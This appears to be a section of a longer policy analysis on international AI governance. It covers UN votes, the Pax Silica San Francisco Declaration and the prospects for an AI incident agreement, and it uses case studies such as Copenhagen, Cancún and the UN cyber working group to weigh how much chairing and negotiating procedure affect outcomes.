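The General Assembly usually acted by consensus on civilian AI. In 2024 it approved one resolution led by the United States and another led by China without a vote, and China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American text, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly departed from this practice in February 2026 with a lopsided vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel. The United States had requested the vote, arguing that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, Particle News reported.

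A Russian draft that November caused a much deeper split. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every UN member, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives this tally, citing the UN's press release, while Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Abstentions do not count towards the result, so the draft won 58% of the votes cast with the support of only 41% of the UN's members.

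The text sets no limits on AI systems. It affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Russia had removed the most disputed passages. Delegations had accused Russia of setting up a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology.

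The changes did not satisfy the critics. The United States said the draft still favoured particular technologies. The EU complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next dialogue. More time, some money for travel and a different sponsor could probably have won some of these votes. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant. In November 2025, a text on consumer product safety sponsored by a vice-chair of the same committee passed by 171 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, according to United Nations records. Product safety is an easier subject, but a vice-chair is also a less divisive sponsor.

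Chumakov said Russia had not meant to split the consensus on AI, and accused some states of opposing priority for developing countries. Russia gained little from the split. The Assembly's plenary was due to consider the draft in December, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

A majority can make better use of a vote by creating a mandate to negotiate. In November 2024 the Second Committee approved a text on international tax cooperation with 125 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. RegFollower reported that nine states voted against it, including Britain, Japan and Canada. When talks on a tax convention opened in early 2025, the United States walked out, but the other opponents stayed to influence the text. Supporters of an agreement on AI incidents could vote for a similar negotiating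 mandate in 2027, when the mandate for the UN dialogue runs out.

### The San Francisco Declaration

About ten days before that vote, a small group had taken the opposite approach. On 15 November, governments in Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The first reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), followed the Financial Times in describing a nine-government accord. The State Department's release, summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), names ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) lists nine, omitting Singapore, and adds that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were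 due to sign the following week.

The signatories agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. These include software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile state a military advantage if it stole them, and the ports, power grids and networks that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules. They would cooperate on these measures through five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience.

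Pax Silica has grown quickly by asking countries for different levels of commitment. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to Lokmat Times. In June 2026, 35 signed a looser statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The stricter November text began with ten signatories. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

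Protecting advanced models from theft reduces one real danger, since a thief could remove their safeguards, but the declaration leaves its members free to build whatever they like. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, presented the initiative as part of a plan to "win the AI race". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle". A group built to keep technology from China is unlikely to bring China in later, so it is a poor starting point for a general agreement on risk.

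In September, Finland and Norway had led a group with nearly the opposite strengths. Their declaration, signed by 22 countries, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment and raised the idea of an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, China and Britain declined to sign, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026).

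### What an agreement can do without the frontier states

The tests in the Finnish and Norwegian text are the right ones, but the governments that would have to order most of them are absent. As a rough illustration, suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 4%, spread in proportion to computing power (roughly 75% American and 15% Chinese), and that an agreement halves the risk wherever it applies. The chance would fall to 3.8% if every country except the United States and China joined, and to 2.2% if only those two did. Strict rules might also push some training from members to outsiders, which would make the first reduction even smaller.

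Defenders of such agreements say that norms can influence even governments that reject them, and the landmine treaty is evidence for this. The record on military AI is less encouraging. In the autumn of 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the nine opponents, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted no. At least five of the world's nine nuclear-armed states therefore opposed even a nonbinding resolution.

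*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a narrower agenda to keep the major powers involved. A new organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks, leave human rights out of its founding text and add other subjects later through optional protocols. This might remove some disputes between Europe and China. It would do less to win over the United States, which objects to strong international rules of any kind. Bayer also argues that if states cannot trust each other even on catastrophic risks, some must be planning to use advanced AI against their adversaries. This conclusion goes too far, because a government may doubt the danger or fear that its rivals will cheat.

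States that don't develop frontier AI can still protect themselves. In the earlier example, country B expected to lose $50 million a year from accidents. If B and its neighbours shared warnings and prepared their hospitals and power grids well enough to cut the damage by a fifth, B would save $10 million a year whatever the United States did. They could also jointly test models that anyone can download. These agreements are worth making now because their benefits do not depend on who else signs.

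Governments with large markets can require common tests for any model sold to their citizens. Bayer proposes a related control, a central register of the interfaces through which other programs use advanced models. Developers that broke the organisation's rules could lose access. Both measures would affect American and Chinese companies that want foreign customers, but neither would cover models that companies use only internally.

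A few other countries have more leverage because they supply what frontier developers need. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Together they could demand safety conditions in exchange for these supplies. They are unlikely to try this against the United States, which protects some of them militarily and has drawn several into its supply-chain group.

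A limit on training advanced models would achieve little if only states that train none adopted it. Those states could still agree on a text that takes effect once states with 90% of the world's AI computing power have joined. At present that would require both the United States and China, so neither would be bound before the other. It would also give each of them a veto like India's over the test ban. The warnings and joint tests should therefore go in a separate agreement that needs only a few ratifications.

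## How much difference procedure makes

A sceptic would say that states reach agreement when their interests allow it, and that people then wrongly credit the procedure. After three years of careful drafting, the United States and Russia still would not accept a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the United States never joined the biosafety protocol, despite Juan Mayr's skill in chairing the negotiations.

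### The argument from interests

The best-known version comes from Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who studied how European governments negotiated their treaties. As Tallberg (2002) summarises it in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, a government's bargaining power depends on how much it values an agreement compared with its best alternative, so governments that need a deal least get the best terms. In models of this kind, if a deal would benefit everyone, governments will find it themselves, and a good chair only saves them time.

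*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) distinguishes two reasons why talks break down. Sometimes no deal is better for every government than its alternatives, and a chair can't change that. In other cases such a deal exists, but governments miss it because each has hidden what it would accept.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such losses can be unavoidable. Suppose one government would give at most v points for a limit on AI training, and another would accept the limit for no less than c points. Each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each government knows only its own. Half the time, a deal would benefit both. But each has a reason to misstate its number, and even the best procedure produces a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 25.

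| Procedure | How often they reach a deal | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect honesty | 50% | 100% |
| Best procedure if both act selfishly | 28% | 84% |
| One side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer | 25% | 75% |

Moravcsik's assumption does not hold, but the sceptic is still partly right. In half the cases there is no deal to find, and the best procedure does only a little better than a crude one. Procedure probably matters more when there are many issues, because governments can then miss more good trades.

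### Copenhagen, 2009

The climate conferences in Copenhagen and Cancún are the usual test of how much procedure matters, because nearly the same governments discussed the same issues a year apart under different hosts. The Copenhagen conference was supposed to produce a comprehensive agreement, but two months beforehand the draft was still 200 pages long and contained about 2,000 bracketed options.

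*Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) describes two rival teams in the Danish government. Connie Hedegaard, the climate minister, wanted to keep working through the official talks. Officials around the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, had lost patience with the talks and were privately testing a compromise draft on selected governments. On the second day of the conference, The Guardian obtained a version that favoured the United States. Most delegations had not known the draft existed.

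When the Danes said in the second week that they would present a compromise, delegates rejected it without reading it. An experienced negotiator later told Walker and Biedenkopf that the proposal was well balanced, but "nobody trusted the Danes anymore".

Rasmussen had taken over as chair for the final days in Copenhagen. A group of 28 leaders tried to write an agreement line by line, and then President Obama settled the main points with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China. More than 110 leaders had come to the conference, so most had no part in the deal. Arguments about procedure had also taken up a full day, and most leaders had flown home before the final plenary met. *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) reports that Rasmussen called for a vote, although the parties had never agreed on a voting rule, and then admitted to the delegates that he did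 not know "your rules".

Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela opposed the leaders' deal, the Copenhagen Accord. The conference only "took note" of it, so it had no official standing as a decision.

### Cancún, 2010

Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, presided in Cancún. Her team spent the year consulting widely, including with the Latin American governments that had opposed the accord, and kept promising that there would be "no Mexican text". Any delegation could join the small groups. Pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, led consultations on the main disputes. Regular open sessions kept everyone informed.

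On the last day Espinosa nevertheless released a compromise text, and the delegates gave her a standing ovation. Delegates would therefore accept a chair's text once they had seen where it came from and trusted the person presenting it.

Bolivia objected in the closing plenary and said it had only asked for a chance to discuss its views. Espinosa answered that governments had been discussing these issues for years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). Third World Network (2010) reported that she ruled that one delegation's objection did not mean there was no consensus, and declared the agreements adopted. The American delegate helped by saying that climate talks had always operated by something closer to general agreement than to consensus. Monheim calls the ruling borderline. The same ruling would have been much harder to make in Copenhagen, where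 five governments objected.

Monheim interviewed 55 negotiators, officials and observers about the Copenhagen and Cancún conferences. All of them said Copenhagen was not transparent, and 97% said it excluded people. For Cancún, 76% called the process transparent and 87% called it inclusive. But the interviewees already knew which conference had failed, and people tend to remember a successful meeting as well run.

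### What else had changed

Monheim argues that interests and power stayed mostly constant between Copenhagen and Cancún, so management must explain much of the difference. Joanna Depledge, a specialist in climate negotiations at Cambridge, accepts that management mattered but questions how much. In her review of his book in *Global Policy*, she points out that Cancún's main achievement was to ratify what Copenhagen had settled. The emission pledges in the Cancún Agreements came from the Copenhagen Accord, which more than 140 countries had endorsed by the time the Cancún conference opened. Cancún also had fewer delegates, few heads of state and much lower expectations.

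The endorsements support both sides. They suggest that most governments could have accepted the accord in Copenhagen, and that the way Rasmussen and the small group handled it was a large part of the problem. Papua New Guinea said in Cancún that Copenhagen had been a procedural failure, not a political one. But the endorsements also gave Espinosa a great advantage over the Danes, who had to get the bargain made. The largest powers had already agreed to it by the time she had to win formal approval.

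Monheim's *The 'power of process'* (2013) adds two more pairs. The biosafety talks failed in Cartagena and succeeded in Montreal, and the trade talks failed in Seattle and succeeded in Doha. In both pairs, he again found more open and skilful management at the second meeting. He conducted 62 interviews for the whole project and attended climate and trade summits.

In every pair the failure came first, which weakens the comparison. By the second meeting, governments knew one another's limits and feared another collapse. Other events helped too. The Doha conference opened two months after the attacks of September 2001, when many ministers were anxious to show that countries could still cooperate.

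Choosing pairs in this way can also create a pattern out of luck. Suppose management made no difference and every conference had an even chance of success. In about 25 of every 100 pairs of consecutive conferences, the first would fail and the second would succeed. A researcher who studied only those 25 pairs would find that the hosts had changed their methods and that participants praised the new ones.

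However, an earlier failure does not guarantee later success. The plastics talks failed in Busan and again in Geneva, under a chair whom many delegates distrusted. When they resume in March 2027, they will be a fairer test of how much procedure matters, because people can judge the methods of the new chair, Julio Cordano, now, before they know the result.

Depledge also observes that many of the Danish and Mexican techniques were similar, but delegates resented them in Copenhagen and welcomed them in Cancún. Techniques that work at one conference may therefore fail at another. She noticed that the successful chairs in Monheim's cases came from developing countries and the unsuccessful ones from rich countries, and she thinks developing countries are quicker to trust one of their own.

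The French presidency of the 2015 Paris conference provided a counterexample. Walker and Biedenkopf, who conducted 31 interviews, found that delegates let the French write compromise text and, in the last two days, move the talks behind closed doors, which they had forbidden the Danes to do. American officials found that the final draft said developed countries "shall", instead of "should", cut emissions across their economies, and warned that the binding word would need approval from a hostile Senate. The French called it a typographical error, an explanation delegates would probably not have accepted from Rasmussen, and changed it without reopening the debate.

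Walker and Biedenkopf conclude that trust in the chair is necessary for success but not sufficient. Two conferences are too few to prove that it is necessary, and Walker and Biedenkopf acknowledge that much else had changed by 2015. The United States and China had made a joint declaration on climate, renewable energy had become far cheaper, and each country could now set its own target, which made the agreement acceptable to governments that would have refused a target set by others.

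Some of these researchers also have a professional interest in finding that the management of negotiations matters, though this does not make their findings wrong. Monheim directs the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations and Walker has been its principal, according to the centre's *Paving the Way for Consensus*. The centre sells advice to conference hosts, and its projects have included advice to the French climate presidency.

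### The power of the chair

Tallberg's *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* examines whether a government can change the result of a negotiation by chairing it. The EU is a good place to study this because its members took turns holding the presidency for six months each. Tallberg studied six cases from 1999 to 2002, under the German, Finnish, French, Swedish and Danish presidencies. He reconstructed each negotiation from documents and interviews, then considered whether it would have ended the same way with a different government in the chair.

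Tallberg found that the presidency gave chairs two advantages. They learned in private what each government would accept, and they controlled the agenda and the timing. They used both to help governments reach agreements and to tilt those agreements towards their own preferences. Many specialists had doubted that the presidency had much influence, and Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the legal service of the EU's Council of Ministers, called it a responsibility without power ("responsabilité sans pouvoir").

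One of his cases concerns a proposed EU law to make car manufacturers pay for recycling old vehicles. In the first half of 1999 the German government, under pressure from its car industry, used the presidency to keep postponing the decision, but it could not stop the law. Ministers adopted their common position in July, weeks after Finland took over the presidency.

Tallberg chose presidencies with strong preferences, because a chair's influence is hard to see when the chair already wants the middle position. That was a sensible way to detect influence, but it does not show how much a typical chair has. EU ministers also take many decisions by majority, while a UN chair usually needs every government's consent, and Tallberg expects chairs to have less room to shape the outcome under consensus. He found similar influence in talks on security, trade, the law of the sea, ozone and climate, though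 he studied them in less depth than the EU cases.

The French had some of this influence in Paris, even though decisions were made by consensus. Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees said that the French usually picked the more ambitious of two options when no government's limits ruled it out. Tallberg does not claim that a skilful chair is necessary for agreement, and his evidence is more persuasive about how the chair affects who gains from a deal than about how the chair affects whether a deal is reached.

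### Agreement by deletion: cyber security

In July 2025 a UN working group on cyber security, open to every member state, adopted its final report by consensus, even though Russia was at war with Ukraine and several members accused one another of hacking. The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, reached agreement largely by removing or softening text that any member could not accept. The table draws on Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* and Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025).

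| Subject | Some of those who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using technology "exclusively" for peaceful purposes | United States, Italy, Brazil | The word "exclusively" went |
| Cybercrime as a threat to peace | Russia, China, Iran | Crime "could potentially" affect peace |
| A list of critical sectors, such as health and energy | Russia | No list |
| A separate group on international law | United States and European states, which feared it would lead to a treaty | No separate group |
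| A paragraph of its own for ransomware | Russia and China warned against overemphasis | A mention only |

Every camp lost something, which probably made the deletions easier to accept. The report also created a permanent body to continue the talks, with a yearly plenary, two specialist groups and a review every five years. Governments adopted the report by 11 a.m. on the last day, unusually early for this group.

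Global Partners Digital suspects that the group finished early because its text had been reduced to what every state would accept. It criticises Gafoor for removing previously agreed language on international law, and Western governments for not insisting on it. Digital Watch is more positive and reports that states confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. Both say the group left the harder questions, including how that law applies, to the new body.

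Procedure alone does not explain the result. The working group's mandate was running out, and governments remembered 2018, when the General Assembly voted to create two rival cyber groups, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Nearly all of them preferred a single forum, where Russia could keep proposing a treaty and Western governments could keep opposing it.

A chair can reach consensus by deleting disputed clauses only if no government insists on a clause that another refuses. That condition was not met at the August 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia alone blocked a final text that expressed concern about military activity near Ukraine's nuclear power plants, even though the text did not name Russia. Ukraine's supporters would probably not have accepted a text that left the subject out.

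### How large the effect is

No study provides a reliable figure for how much difference procedure makes. The chance of an agreement is the chance that an acceptable deal exists, multiplied by the chance that negotiators find and adopt it if it does. Good procedure mainly improves the second. Suppose it raises that chance from 50% to 90%. The chance of agreement then rises from 40% to 72% if an acceptable deal is 80% likely to exist, but only from 5% to 9% if one is 10% likely to exist.

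Monheim's pairs give a rough idea of what bad management costs when a deal is within reach.

| Subject | Failure | Agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | Cartagena, February 1999 | Montreal, January 2000 | 11 months |
| Trade | Seattle, December 1999 | Doha, November 2001 | 23 months |
| Climate | Copenhagen, December 2009 | Cancún, December 2010 | 12 months |

Even if management caused all three failures, it only delayed agreement, by one or two years. The harm could be greater, because the sample omits talks that never recovered from a bad conference. A year's delay is also more serious for AI than for most subjects, because the technology changes so quickly.

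The evidence therefore supports the view that procedure has a moderate effect, which depends heavily on the circumstances. Procedure is most likely to change the outcome when the important governments would accept a deal and the remaining objectors are few or object mainly to how they have been treated. At Copenhagen, the important governments would have accepted a deal by the last day, and Rasmussen's mistakes on the final night may well have decided the result.

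When a powerful government prefers no agreement, a chair can usually change only the wording. The autonomous weapons talks produced a shared description of the weapons but no duty to restrict them.

The US government prefers no agreement to strong rules on AI, so better chairing is unlikely to win it over. A duty to warn other countries about serious AI incidents is more promising, but a leaked draft or a badly run final night of negotiations could still delay it by a year.
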